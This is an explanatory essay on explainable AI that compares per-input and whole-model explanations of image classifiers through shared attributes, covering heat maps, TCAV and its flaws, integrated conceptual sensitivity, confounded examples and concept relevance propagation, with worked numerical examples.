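# Local and global explanations of predictive models through shared human-understandable attributes

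## Per-input and whole-model explanations, and what shared attributes are

A predictive model is a computer program that takes an input and produces a guess about it. The input might be a photograph, a loan application or a patient's record, and the output might be the label "truck", a credit decision or a diagnosis. Engineers make most modern models by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody can tell why a model produced an output just by looking at those numbers. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain outputs in terms people can understand.

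A local explanation gives the reason a model produced its output for one particular input. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over a class of inputs, or over all of them. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a medical model. A local explanation covers why one patient received a particular diagnosis, and a global explanation covers why a whole set of patients generally receives it. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026), a local explanation may also cover a small neighbourhood of closely similar inputs.

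In *Managing explanations*, a paper on financial regulation, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) assign local explanations mainly to individual customers and global ones to developers, validators and regulators. A customer wants to know, for example, that the bank refused their loan because they earn £30,000 a year and would have approved it at £45,000. *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, in the AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text, gives people a legal right to this kind of explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to reach a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

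None of this helps an auditor much. The auditor wants to know whether the bank's model relies on something improper across all applicants, and one applicant's £30,000 doesn't show how the model treats the next. Reading a handful of local explanations is also risky, because bad behaviour can be rare. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, recall a well-known case from PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection. About a fifth of its training pictures of horses carried a watermark, and models learned to use watermarks as a shortcut to the label. An auditor who reads five explanations could easily miss the watermarked horses. A class-wide summary covers all the horse pictures, but the four-fifths without a watermark dilute the signal.

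It is useful to have both local and global explanations, expressed in the same attributes. Schrouff and colleagues point out that if one method produces both, a user can compare a single case with the average for its class and find what is unusual about it.

### Why heat maps do not average

The models in most of this research are image classifiers, which pick one label for each image from a fixed list. The model receives the image as a grid of pixels, each described by a few numbers for its colour. It computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score.

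The usual local explanation for such a model is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by its importance to the score. Many heat maps use the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one pixel's value changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) write it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* as ∂hₖ(x)/∂xₐ,ᵦ, where hₖ(x) is the score of class k for image x and xₐ,ᵦ is the value of the pixel at position (a, b). If the gradient at a pixel is 0.3, raising that pixel's value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.003.

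If we average the heat maps of a thousand truck photographs, the average at a given position doesn't measure the importance of any one thing, because that position may show a tyre in one photograph, wet road in another and a cloud in a third. A bank's table of applicants doesn't have this problem, because the income column holds income in every row. This is why Schrouff and colleagues say that pixel importance belongs to one image and can't simply be averaged over a class. Kim and colleagues give the example of two cat pictures, where the ears are brighter in one heat map than in the other. A person can only judge how important ears are to the label "cat" by going through the maps one by one and forming an impression.

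Grouping similar heat maps, as an earlier method does, doesn't solve the problem. Hinns and Martens argue that this method would probably split a watermark that moves from corner to corner into several clusters, one per corner, when the auditor needs to see a single watermark.

Even for a single image, a heat map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The heat map highlights the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether the colour or the shape of those parts mattered. In another example, a model estimates the ages of three people. All three heat maps highlight the area around the eyes, but the evidence is large irises for the small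 child, more visible white of the eye for the young adult, and wrinkles and tear sacs for the person over sixty. Researchers still treat this limitation of heat maps as an open problem, and it motivates *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026).

Averaging heatmaps across pictures works once the regions have names. Hinns and Martens use a separate program to outline parts such as "mane" or "eyes" in each picture, take the mean heat inside each outline, and then average by name across pictures. In a test on animal pictures with watermarks added in random corners, the watermark scored 0.0135, the mane 0.0051 and the hooves 0.0013. These values are meaningful only relative to one another. The watermark's changing position no longer mattered because its values were averaged by name. The names come from the outlining program, so a high value for "eyes" means that pixels around the eyes affected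 the classifier's score, but doesn't establish that anything inside the classifier corresponds to eyes.

### Attributes, activations and weights

An attribute is a property of inputs that a person can recognise, represented by a number computed from the input. Typical attributes of images are "wheels", "stripes" and "red". Many papers call attributes "concepts", and work on language models calls them "features". The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) repeats an earlier definition broad enough to include a colour, an object or even an idea. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines an attribute mathematically, as a function that takes any input and returns a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). In its example, the presence of wheels may help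 explain the label "vehicle". *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) sets no upper limit and allows any number from zero upwards.

That number is the attribute's activation, which is how strongly the attribute is present in the input, according to the model or a second program that interprets the model. All explanations of a model draw on the same set of attributes, called the model's dictionary.

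Activations usually come from the middle of the model. A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, and the layers between input and output are the hidden layers. A method might, for instance, find a direction in the space of hidden-layer values that goes with wheels, and then measure how far a given picture's values lie along it. (Papers often call the raw hidden-layer values "activations" as well, which is a steady source of confusion.)

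The simplest way to turn the activations into a class score is a linear read-out, which multiplies each attribute's activation by a fixed weight for that class and adds up the results. Each product is that attribute's contribution, the amount it adds to or subtracts from the class's score for this input.

Suppose a dictionary has three attributes and the read-out for "truck" gives wheels a weight of 1.5, cargo bed 2.0 and sky −0.5. Sky might count against "truck" because many aeroplanes in the training pictures were flying. Image A shows a truck from the side under an open sky. Image B is a close view of a loaded cargo bed with no wheels in the frame.

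| Attribute | Weight | Activation in A | Contribution in A | Activation in B | Contribution in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cargo bed | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Sky | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Score for "truck" | | | 3.5 | | 4.0 |

The contributions are the local explanation for each image. Image A's truck score comes mostly from its wheels, while the cargo bed adds some and the sky subtracts a little. Image B's truck score comes entirely from its cargo bed.

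An attribute's weight, activation and contribution are easy to confuse, which leads to wrong answers. Cargo bed has the largest weight in the table, but wheels contribute three times as much in image A. Sky has twice the activation of cargo bed in that image, but it lowers the score. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) use weight as an attribute's global importance and weight times activation as its local importance. They warn that ranking attributes by activation alone is misleading. ICE, a 2021 method that Kůr and colleagues restate in their own notation, avoids the confusion by displaying all three numbers for each attribute.

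For a linear read-out, the gradient of the truck score with respect to the wheels activation is the weight, 1.5, even in image B, which has no wheels. The gradient measures how the score would respond to a small increase in that activation. The contribution of the wheels in image A is measured by setting their activation to zero, which lowers the score by 3.0, from 3.5 to 0.5. Kůr and colleagues prove that three common methods must agree whenever the read-out is linear: deleting the attribute, inserting it on its own, and multiplying its gradient by its activation. With a curved read-out, the three methods can give different results.

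### From weights to a global account

A global explanation must include each attribute's weight, which is the same for every image, and also how often and how strongly the attribute occurs. An attribute with an enormous weight that appears in one truck picture in a million has almost no effect on how the model handles trucks overall. Elisha and colleagues therefore measure the share of a class's images in which an attribute appears, and discard attributes that appear too rarely.

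Counting absences as zeros can change which attribute ranks highest. Averaged over both truck images, cargo bed contributes 2.5 and wheels 1.5. Averaged only over the images that contain the attribute, cargo bed still contributes 2.5, but wheels contribute 3.0. Both averages are legitimate summaries, and Hinns and Martens offer both for their named segments. Before averaging, Parekh and colleagues divide each contribution by the largest absolute contribution in the same image, which puts high-scoring and low-scoring images on one scale. They call the result relevance.

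All of this assumes that an attribute means the same thing in every image. The "wheels" attribute does if its value tracks wheels. If the value were high for wheels in one image and for wall clocks in the next, averaging it across images would be no more meaningful than averaging the value of a pixel.

In the truck example, the contributions add up exactly to the score, a property that Kůr and colleagues call attribution completeness. Many real methods lack this property. In *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a method that scores attributes chosen by the user, the contributions need not add up to the score. "Car" and "wheel" overlap, for example, so adding their contributions would count some evidence twice. Some researchers don't use sums at all. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines one kind of explanation as a set of attributes that guarantees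 the prediction as long as they stay unchanged.

The same arithmetic appears in work on language models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw a graph of features to describe how a model built by the AI company Anthropic completes a given prompt. The strength of the link from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times a weight. The researchers can also study weights that hold across many prompts, but they found these often harder to read than the graph for a single prompt because the weights interfere with one another. *Query Circuits* traces how a language model answers one particular prompt. It responds to earlier work that had mapped general abilities, such as working out who receives something in a sentence, without explaining any single answer.

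### Two choices behind every method

A post-hoc explanation describes a finished model without changing it. A model is interpretable by design if it is built or trained from the start so that people can read explanations from it. Decision trees, which reach an output through a chain of if-then rules, are the standard example. The distinction is less clear for explanations that use attributes, as Poeta and colleagues note, because the by-design models are still deep neural networks, just with one layer required to represent attributes explicitly.

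The weighted sum in the truck example could come from a model that is interpretable by design or from a post-hoc method. If it is the classifier's own last step, then 3.0 for wheels is part of the calculation that produced the label. It could instead belong to an interpreter, a second, simpler model that restates the classifier's output in terms of attributes. In that case 3.0 is a fact about the interpreter, and its value as an explanation depends on how well the interpreter matches the classifier, including its fidelity, or how closely it reproduces the classifier's outputs. Post-hoc methods are practical because people who already have an accurate model can keep it. According to Parekh and colleagues, critics usually doubt that post-hoc explanations are faithful to the model, and object that models interpretable by design may lose accuracy.

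The other choice is whether people name the attributes in advance or an algorithm learns them. Poeta and colleagues use the example of bird recognition. An expert can decide that beaks matter and label pictures accordingly, or an algorithm can group the network's hidden-layer values and find, for example, a cluster of green birds that nobody had specified. Named attributes have a meaning from the outset, but they usually require labelling and cover only what somebody thought of. A learnt attribute, by contrast, starts as a list of numbers with no meaning attached, as Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) observe in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*. Someone then has to work out that attribute 17, for instance, represents "wheels".

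Researchers hold four main views on where attributes should come from. Kim and colleagues let people choose them, Achtibat and colleagues look for them inside a trained model, Parekh and colleagues train an interpreter alongside the model, and the builders of by-design models make the model base its predictions on attributes. They disagree on whether per-input explanations together explain the whole model, whether an explanation accurately describes what the model computes, how to establish what a learnt attribute means, and whether explanations help people understand the model better.

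## The case for attributes chosen by people

Been Kim, a researcher at Google, thinks an explanation should use the vocabulary of the person who wants it. People should therefore choose the attributes, supply examples of each one, and test whether the model responds to them. In Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019), Kim points out that people describe a photograph by saying it shows a dog with puffy hair, rather than by giving the colour values of pixels 100 to 200.

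Kim's main example is a doctor who looks for fused glands when diagnosing cancer and wants to know whether the model responds to them too. The doctor may also suspect that the model responds to something irrelevant, such as a bluish tint in some images. Experts like this already have hypotheses to test, so they don't want a program to hand them a list of attributes. Kim also prefers to explain finished models, since organisations already use so many of them.

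### Turning examples into a direction

Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes influence a model's label "zebra". They collect pictures of striped things, which needn't come from the model's training data, and a second set of random pictures. They run both sets through the model, record the values in one hidden layer, and train a linear classifier, which finds a flat boundary between the two sets of values. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the arrow perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side. It represents the direction for "striped" in that layer.

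In a layer with only two values, the striped pictures might cluster around (3, 1) and the random ones around (1, 1). The boundary is then the line where the first value equals 2, and the CAV is (1, 0). Real layers can have hundreds of thousands of values, but the procedure is the same.

The model doesn't change, and the user needs few pictures. Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per attribute from an image search and found that "arms" mattered more to the label "dumbbell" than the other attributes they tried. To check that a CAV means what its label suggests, they sort new pictures by how closely they match the CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, because the CAV represented business suits as well as chief executives.

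The next step is to measure whether the class score responds to the direction. Write *a* for the hidden-layer values of one input, *h*(*a*) for the class score that the rest of the model computes from them, and *v* for the CAV scaled to length one. The sensitivity is a directional derivative:

S = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*

This is the rate at which the score changes as *a* moves along *v*. If the gradient ∇*h*(*a*) is (0.4, −0.2) and *v* is (1, 0), then S is 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score.

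S applies to a single image. To describe a whole class, Kim and colleagues (2018) used the TCAV ("testing with CAVs") score, which is the share of the class's images for which S is positive. If S for "striped" is positive in 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.8. A score near 0.5 means the attribute has no consistent influence. Because any two sets of pictures will produce some CAV, they repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept an attribute only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5.

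TCAV confirmed some obvious things, such as the importance of red to "fire engine", and found some unwelcome ones, such as the importance of "female" to "apron". When it was applied to a model that grades diabetic eye disease, a type of aneurysm typical of the next grade up scored high for mild disease. The model did often grade mild cases too high, and the doctor who reviewed the results wanted it to give that sign less weight.

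### Why counting signs fails

Researchers still use CAVs widely, but the sign count has a serious flaw. It can rate an attribute as significant when the network practically ignores it. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Shalit and Kim, 2019) introduced BARS, a very simple set of images. Each is a noisy black image containing a red or green bar, either horizontal or vertical. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to predict only the orientation, on data where colour and orientation were unrelated. The network got every test image right, and changing a bar's colour moved the predicted probability by only about 0.001 on average. TCAV still rated colour as significant in two of the network's three layers.

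The network's output did not depend on colour, but a linear classifier could still separate red from green perfectly using the network's hidden layers. A CAV shows that information is present, and the sensitivity is meant to show that the model uses it. Counting only the signs of the sensitivity discards its size, which is the part that matters.

This problem can be severe in the last layer of a two-class model. The model computes a probability σ(*w* · *a* + *b*), where *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The curve's slope, σ′, is always positive, so the sensitivity, σ′ × (*w* · *v*), has the same sign as *w* · *v*, which is the same for every image. If *w* · *v* is 0.001 for colour, every image counts as positive and TCAV is 1. If a fresh set of examples tilts the CAV slightly and *w* · *v* becomes −0.001,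 TCAV is 0. TCAV can almost never be 0.5, the correct score for an attribute the model ignores. Schrouff and colleagues found that scores for irrelevant attributes jumped between 0 and 1 from one resampling of the examples to the next.

Using the size of the gradient doesn't fully solve the problem either, because of saturation. Suppose a model's probability of "truck" is σ(6 × wheels), and a picture has a wheels activation of 1. The probability is 0.998, and without the wheels it would be 0.5. But the curve is nearly flat at 0.998, so the gradient with respect to wheels is only about 0.015. This makes the wheels look irrelevant, even though they raise the probability by almost 0.5.

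### Integrated conceptual sensitivity

Schrouff and colleagues fixed both problems in 2021 by borrowing from integrated gradients, a method for scoring pixels that Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan published in 2017. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input *x*′ that is supposed to carry no information, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input *x*. The score of pixel *i* is the change in that pixel times the average gradient along the way:

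IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The path crosses both the steep and flat parts of the curve, so saturation no longer gives important pixels scores near zero. In the truck example, the average gradient along the path is 0.498, which equals the rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.998. The scores of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′).

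Integrated conceptual sensitivity, or ICS, does the same thing in a hidden layer and along a CAV:

ICS = ((*a* − *a*′) · *v*) × ∫₀¹ ∇*h*(*a*′ + α(*a* − *a*′)) · *v* dα

The first factor is how much more of the attribute the input has than the baseline *a*′. The second is the average sensitivity along the path between them. ICS therefore measures the attribute's contribution, as activation times weight does in a linear read-out, but it also works when the read-out is nonlinear.

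The formula becomes much simpler if the baseline is the input itself with some of the attribute taken out, *a*′ = *a* − λ*v*, where λ is the amount removed. The path from *a*′ to *a* then runs exactly along *v*. The first factor is λ, and λ times the sensitivity at any point is the rate at which *h* changes along the path. Adding up the rate of change from start to finish gives the total change:

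ICS = *h*(*a*) − *h*(*a*′)

The ICS score is the model's probability for the input minus its probability once the attribute is removed, so calculating it doesn't require an integral. For a global explanation, Schrouff and colleagues average the ICS scores of many images, including their magnitudes. Local and global scores are therefore in the same units, and a user can compare one zebra picture with the whole class. As with Visual-TCAV, the scores of different attributes don't necessarily add up to the model's output.

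#### Tests with a known answer

On BARS, ICS gave local scores near +50% for orientation when the bar was vertical, near −50% when it was horizontal, and near zero for colour. The global comparison used the model contrast score, which Yang and Kim (2019) proposed in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. It is an attribute's score in a model trained to predict that attribute, minus its highest score in a model for which the attribute is irrelevant. The ideal contrast for TCAV is 0.5, because the attribute should score 1 in the first model and 0.5 in the second, while for ICS a higher contrast is better.

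TCAV's contrast for orientation had a 95% interval from 0 to 1 in all three layers, so a user could have got any answer. ICS, using a black image as the baseline, had a median contrast between 0.33 and 0.42, with narrow intervals.

Yang and Kim's test images, called BAM, are more realistic. They show objects such as dogs pasted onto scenes such as bedrooms. One model is trained to classify the object and another to classify the scene. The table gives Schrouff and colleagues' median contrasts in the last layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, with 95% intervals in brackets.

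| Attribute | TCAV | ICS, attribute removed | ICS, black image | ICS, undecided baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.75 (0.70 to 0.79) | 0.17 (0.15 to 0.20) | 0.05 (0.03 to 0.05) |
| Bird | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.73 (0.66 to 0.77) | 0.15 (0.12 to 0.18) | 0.06 (0.04 to 0.07) |
| Bedroom | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.90 (0.87 to 0.92) | 0.19 (0.16 to 0.22) | 0.04 (0.03 to 0.05) |
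| Bamboo forest | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.89) | 0.92 (0.90 to 0.94) | 0.21 (0.18 to 0.23) | 0.03 (0.02 to 0.03) |

The undecided baseline is the point where the model's prediction is most uncertain. ICS separates relevant from irrelevant attributes with every baseline here, though the size of the gap varies greatly. Yang and Kim earlier found that TCAV had the best contrast of the methods they compared, but the others were heat maps. An average over many CAVs may also look sensible when the individual scores are mostly 0 or 1.

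#### Zebras and basketball

Real photographs come with no answer key, so the results on them are illustrations. For "zebra", Schrouff and colleagues found high scores for "striped" and "horse" with both methods. TCAV gave "dotted" 0.18 and "zigzagged" 0.0002, which would mean that both attributes count strongly against "zebra". Their ICS scores overlapped with those of meaningless directions, which is more believable. In three hand-picked photographs, "horse" mattered more when the zebra was far away and "striped" mattered more in close-up. (The same class later served in a test of whether explanations help people predict a model.)

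For "basketball", TCAV gave the ball, jersey, floor and hoop the maximum score of 1, gender 0.85 and race 0.91. ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second, and its scores for race and gender were indistinguishable from those of meaningless directions. An auditor would therefore conclude from TCAV that the model is biased and from ICS that it isn't.

I would not clear the model on this evidence, and Schrouff and colleagues don't either. The classifier behind the race CAV was right only about 75% of the time, against about 99% for the objects. ICS shrinks when the CAV is poor. In the last layer of a two-class model with the undecided baseline, it equals

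ICS = cos²θ × (σ(*w* · *a* + *b*) − 0.5)

where θ is the angle between the CAV and the model's weights *w*. A CAV that ought to line up with the weights but is 60 degrees off loses three-quarters of its score. A score near zero can therefore mean that the model ignores race or that the CAV is a bad measure of it.

### Dependence on the baseline

Every ICS score is relative to a baseline, and a neutral baseline is hard to find. The BARS network gave a black image a 62% probability of containing a vertical bar and a blank white image a 100% probability.

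The natural reply is to choose the baseline that fits the question. To learn what stripes add, someone should compare the picture with the same picture minus its stripes, but they then have to decide how much to remove. If λ is tiny, every attribute looks unimportant, and if it is huge, every attribute looks important. Schrouff and colleagues used λ = 100 in the ResNet50 test above and left the choice of λ to future work.

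A fixed λ also causes problems for local explanations. If wheels have a weight of 1.5 in a truck score, removing two units of "wheels" from any picture lowers the score by 3.0. This happens even when the picture has no wheels, because the subtraction takes the activation below zero. Schrouff and colleagues offer another baseline that avoids this by moving the input only as far as the CAV classifier's boundary, where the attribute is neither present nor absent.

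With either baseline, the subtraction may leave hidden-layer values that no real picture produces, and the model's response to them may be a poor guide to how it treats real pictures. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, also use attributes that people understand, but they change the input instead of the hidden layer. They write down how the attributes cause one another, change one attribute, generate the picture that would result, and calculate the probability that the change is enough to produce a different label. This gives both local and global explanations without a hidden-layer baseline. However, someone has to supply a correct causal model and a good picture generator, which is difficult for anything more complicated than faces.

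### Unreliable directions

A few dozen pictures are too few to determine a direction in a space with many thousands of dimensions. On BARS, Schrouff and colleagues cut the number of examples per dimension from 30 to 0.1, and the contrast score for ICS fell from 45% to 15%. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the example pictures recovered some of the loss on BAM, mainly in the deeper layers.

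Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how much of the instability comes from the random counterexamples. They proved that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of counterexamples. The variance of any single image's sensitivity falls at the same rate, but the variance of the TCAV score often falls at first and then levels off. This happens because some images have a sensitivity close to zero. However precise the CAV becomes, a tiny change still flips their signs, and they tend to flip together. A user might therefore get a TCAV score of 0.7 on one run and 0.5 on the next.

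Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging TCAV over several runs with modest N. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, instead recommend using all the examples for a single good CAV and replacing the yes-or-no vote with a gradual one, where a sensitivity near zero counts as about half a vote. Under some statistical assumptions, one CAV then gives the same average result as many, with no more variance. The two recommendations are compatible, since the first is for people who keep the yes-or-no vote. I find the second more convincing because it removes the cause of the instability. However, one setting of α-TCAV gives the probability that the sensitivity is positive, so a tiny effect measured very precisely would still score close to 1, which leaves the BARS problem unsolved.

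All this concerns only the random pictures, because Wenkmann and Garreau hold the user's own examples fixed. A perfectly stable CAV can therefore still represent the wrong concept.

Scores can also depend on the layer tested. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found a network in which "cross" appeared to count for a class in one layer and against it in another, even though the CAVs in both layers identified crosses more than 93% of the time. Such complete disagreement occurred in about 2% of the cases they tested on an ImageNet classifier. They advise users to test several layers. *E-TCAV* (2026) reports that scores agree across the layers of a network's final block when a different, signal-based method computes the CAVs.

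### Confounded examples

I think the most damaging objection is that attributes occur together in the example pictures. When Goyal and colleagues made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green, TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0, although the network had learned to ignore it. In Nicolson and colleagues' artificial images, the only red shapes were triangles. The CAV for "red" therefore pointed partly towards "triangle", and red got a high score for the class "striped triangles", even though the network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, whatever their colour.

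ICS measures the effect of moving along a direction, so it cannot separate attributes that the direction mixes together. If the direction for red also captures triangles, the score for red includes the effect of triangles. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest inspecting the examples carefully or using causal methods.

One way to separate similar directions is to adjust them until they are at right angles. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) does this with the CAVs for "beard" and "necktie", which resemble each other because both attributes tend to appear in photographs of men. The adjustment made it easier to remove one attribute without affecting the other.

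Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *ICON decomposition* that testing attributes one at a time is a mistake. Their method analyses all the supplied attributes and the correct label together, and calculates what share of the variation in a layer each one explains given the others. When two attributes overlap, the method assigns the variation they both explain to the stronger one.

They tested this on skin-cancer classifiers. They trained one model on images without a particular microscope artefact, a mark they could paste into images, so that model can't have learned to rely on it. They then audited the model with images in which the artefact appeared increasingly often with melanoma. ICON gave the artefact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers every time. A standard linear classifier's score for it rose as high as 12%, and CAV-based scores stayed high throughout.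 In models that had learned the artefact as a shortcut, the importance ICON gave it rose to 43% as the shortcut grew stronger.

This is the best answer so far to the confounding objection, but it has two limits. Giving shared credit to the stronger attribute understates the weaker one if the model uses both. ICON also describes a layer across a whole set of images, so it gives a global audit but not the matching local explanations that ICS was built to give.

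### Attributes nobody thought to test

People won't collect pictures of watermarks to test a model unless they suspect it relies on them. When Quanta Magazine asked Kim about this problem, she mentioned work on discovering attributes automatically, but said that the conversation between people and machines is central and that experts in high-stakes fields usually already have a list of attributes.

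That reply works well for a doctor checking known signs of disease, but badly for finding the unexpected. Kim partly concedes this in later work. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that models have concepts for which people have no words. It cites a study that extracted new chess ideas from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. The paper proposes coining new words for such concepts and learning what they mean by using them. People would still explain models in language, but some of the words would name concepts that came from the models.

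ICON can at least indicate that a list is too short, because it reports how much of a layer's variation the supplied attributes leave unexplained. A large remainder may mean that the model relies on something missing from the list, or that it encodes a listed attribute in a way that a linear method can't detect. Rane and colleagues can't identify what the unexplained variation represents, only measure it.

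## The case for attributes found inside a trained model

When people supply the attributes, an explanation can only include attributes they thought of. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) avoid this limit by taking the attributes from the model's hidden-layer values. Nobody has to label examples of each attribute or retrain the model.

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) examine a standard classifier that labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". Their method traced the label mainly to two attributes. One looked like dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and the other looked like ski trousers, which people often wear to clear snow from a drive. An auditor would be unlikely to collect pictures of ski trousers to find out why a model predicts "shovel".

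### Concept relevance propagation

The simplest approach is to treat the network's existing parts as attributes. Most image classifiers in this research are convolutional networks. Each layer applies a set of filters, or small pattern detectors, at every position in the image. The values that one filter produces across all positions form a channel. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), introduced by Achtibat and colleagues, treats each channel as an attribute.

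CRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that makes heat maps by dividing the class score among the pixels. It starts with the score at the output and works backwards one layer at a time. Each neuron, a unit holding one number, divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. If neuron *i* has the value aᵢ and feeds neuron *j* through the weight wᵢⱼ, it contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to *j*'s total input, zⱼ. It therefore receives this share of *j*'s relevance, Rⱼ:

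Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

The relevance of neuron *i* is the sum of the shares it receives from all the neurons it feeds. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the values in the heat map add up to the score.

Suppose a truck score of 4.0 comes from two channels, with 3.0 from wheels and 1.0 from cargo bed. The wheels channel got two-thirds of its input from a patch of the image showing a tyre and one-third from a patch of road. The cargo-bed channel got half from the tyre patch and half from a side panel. Relevance then flows back like this:

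| Patch | Through wheels | Through cargo bed | Ordinary heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Road | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Side panel | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

An ordinary heat map shows only the last column, which mixes the two attributes. CRP separates them with a mask. When the backward pass reaches the chosen layer, CRP sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero, then continues the pass to the pixels. The resulting map shows where that attribute lies in the image, and the sum of its values shows how much the attribute adds to the score.

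The map doesn't show what the channel responds to in general. To show this, CRP uses a procedure called relevance maximisation to find pictures in a dataset for which the channel was especially relevant, then shows the user the relevant parts. The ordinary heat map for the photograph of the northern flicker could not separate colour from shape, but the reference pictures for one important channel were all red. The most relevant channel was one for dotted texture on the bird's body. The "red spot" channel was also the second most relevant in part of the tail, where the bird has a red stripe that a person might overlook.

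The same calculation can stop at an earlier layer instead of continuing to the pixels, which shows how the network builds one attribute from simpler ones. In a picture of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird, a channel for "animal on branch" depended on earlier channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

Achtibat and colleagues call this kind of explanation "glocal". The local part identifies the channels that mattered for one prediction, and the global part shows what those channels respond to across a dataset. Together, they don't give a global explanation of a class. A user may know that a channel generally responds to red spots without knowing how much red spots matter across the model's predictions for flickers. To find out, the user would have to combine the channel's relevance over many flicker pictures.

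### Finding a watermark and switching it off

Achtibat and colleagues used CRP to investigate a picture of a safe from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The ordinary heat map highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark. The reference pictures for the most relevant channels in that band showed white strokes in written characters. They then set the 20 most relevant channels to zero, one after another, and recorded the model's confidence in its four leading labels. The watermark had helped the model, but the model could still recognise the safe without those channels.

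They also started from one of the channels and looked for the classes that used it. Channel 361 was highly relevant to "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener", and pictures in those classes had similar watermarks, some too faint to see easily. But the model also used channel 361 to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, where thin white lines are good evidence, so deleting the channel could make the model worse at recognising pumas. Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting only the affected classes.

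This is strong evidence for looking inside the model. The researchers started with one odd heat map and found a list of contaminated classes without collecting any examples of watermarks, though they still had to notice the band in the first picture. The switching-off test covered only one safe, so it doesn't show how often the model would fail on safes without those channels.

### Channels with several meanings

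One objection is that a channel may not correspond to a single attribute. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a channel in a standard classifier that responds to both fox ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular, and another that responds to both the tails and the paws of squirrels.

Several channels can also respond to the same thing. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this and examine four channels that respond to buttons or keys. The model uses these channels differently, so merging them into one "buttons" attribute would lose information. The two channels for round buttons count towards "remote control" and against "laptop", while a channel for keyboard layouts does the opposite. The fourth matters most for typewriters. These differences are visible only in the channels' relevance, because their activations look similar.

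CRP can therefore be used when several channels share a theme, as long as the user studies them together. A single channel with several meanings is harder to explain, because masking cannot separate those meanings. Other methods avoid this problem by defining an attribute as a direction in the layer, such as a CAV, which can combine many channels. The same channel can then contribute to many attributes.

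### Clusters of image segments

ACE, which Ghorbani and colleagues published in 2019, was an early attempt to find such directions automatically. It takes about 50 pictures of one class and cuts each into segments at three scales, to capture textures, parts of objects and whole objects. It enlarges each segment to the size of a normal picture, runs it through the network and groups segments whose hidden-layer values are close together. A group of tyres, for example, becomes one attribute. ACE discards segments that don't fit any group well and then calculates a TCAV score for each group.

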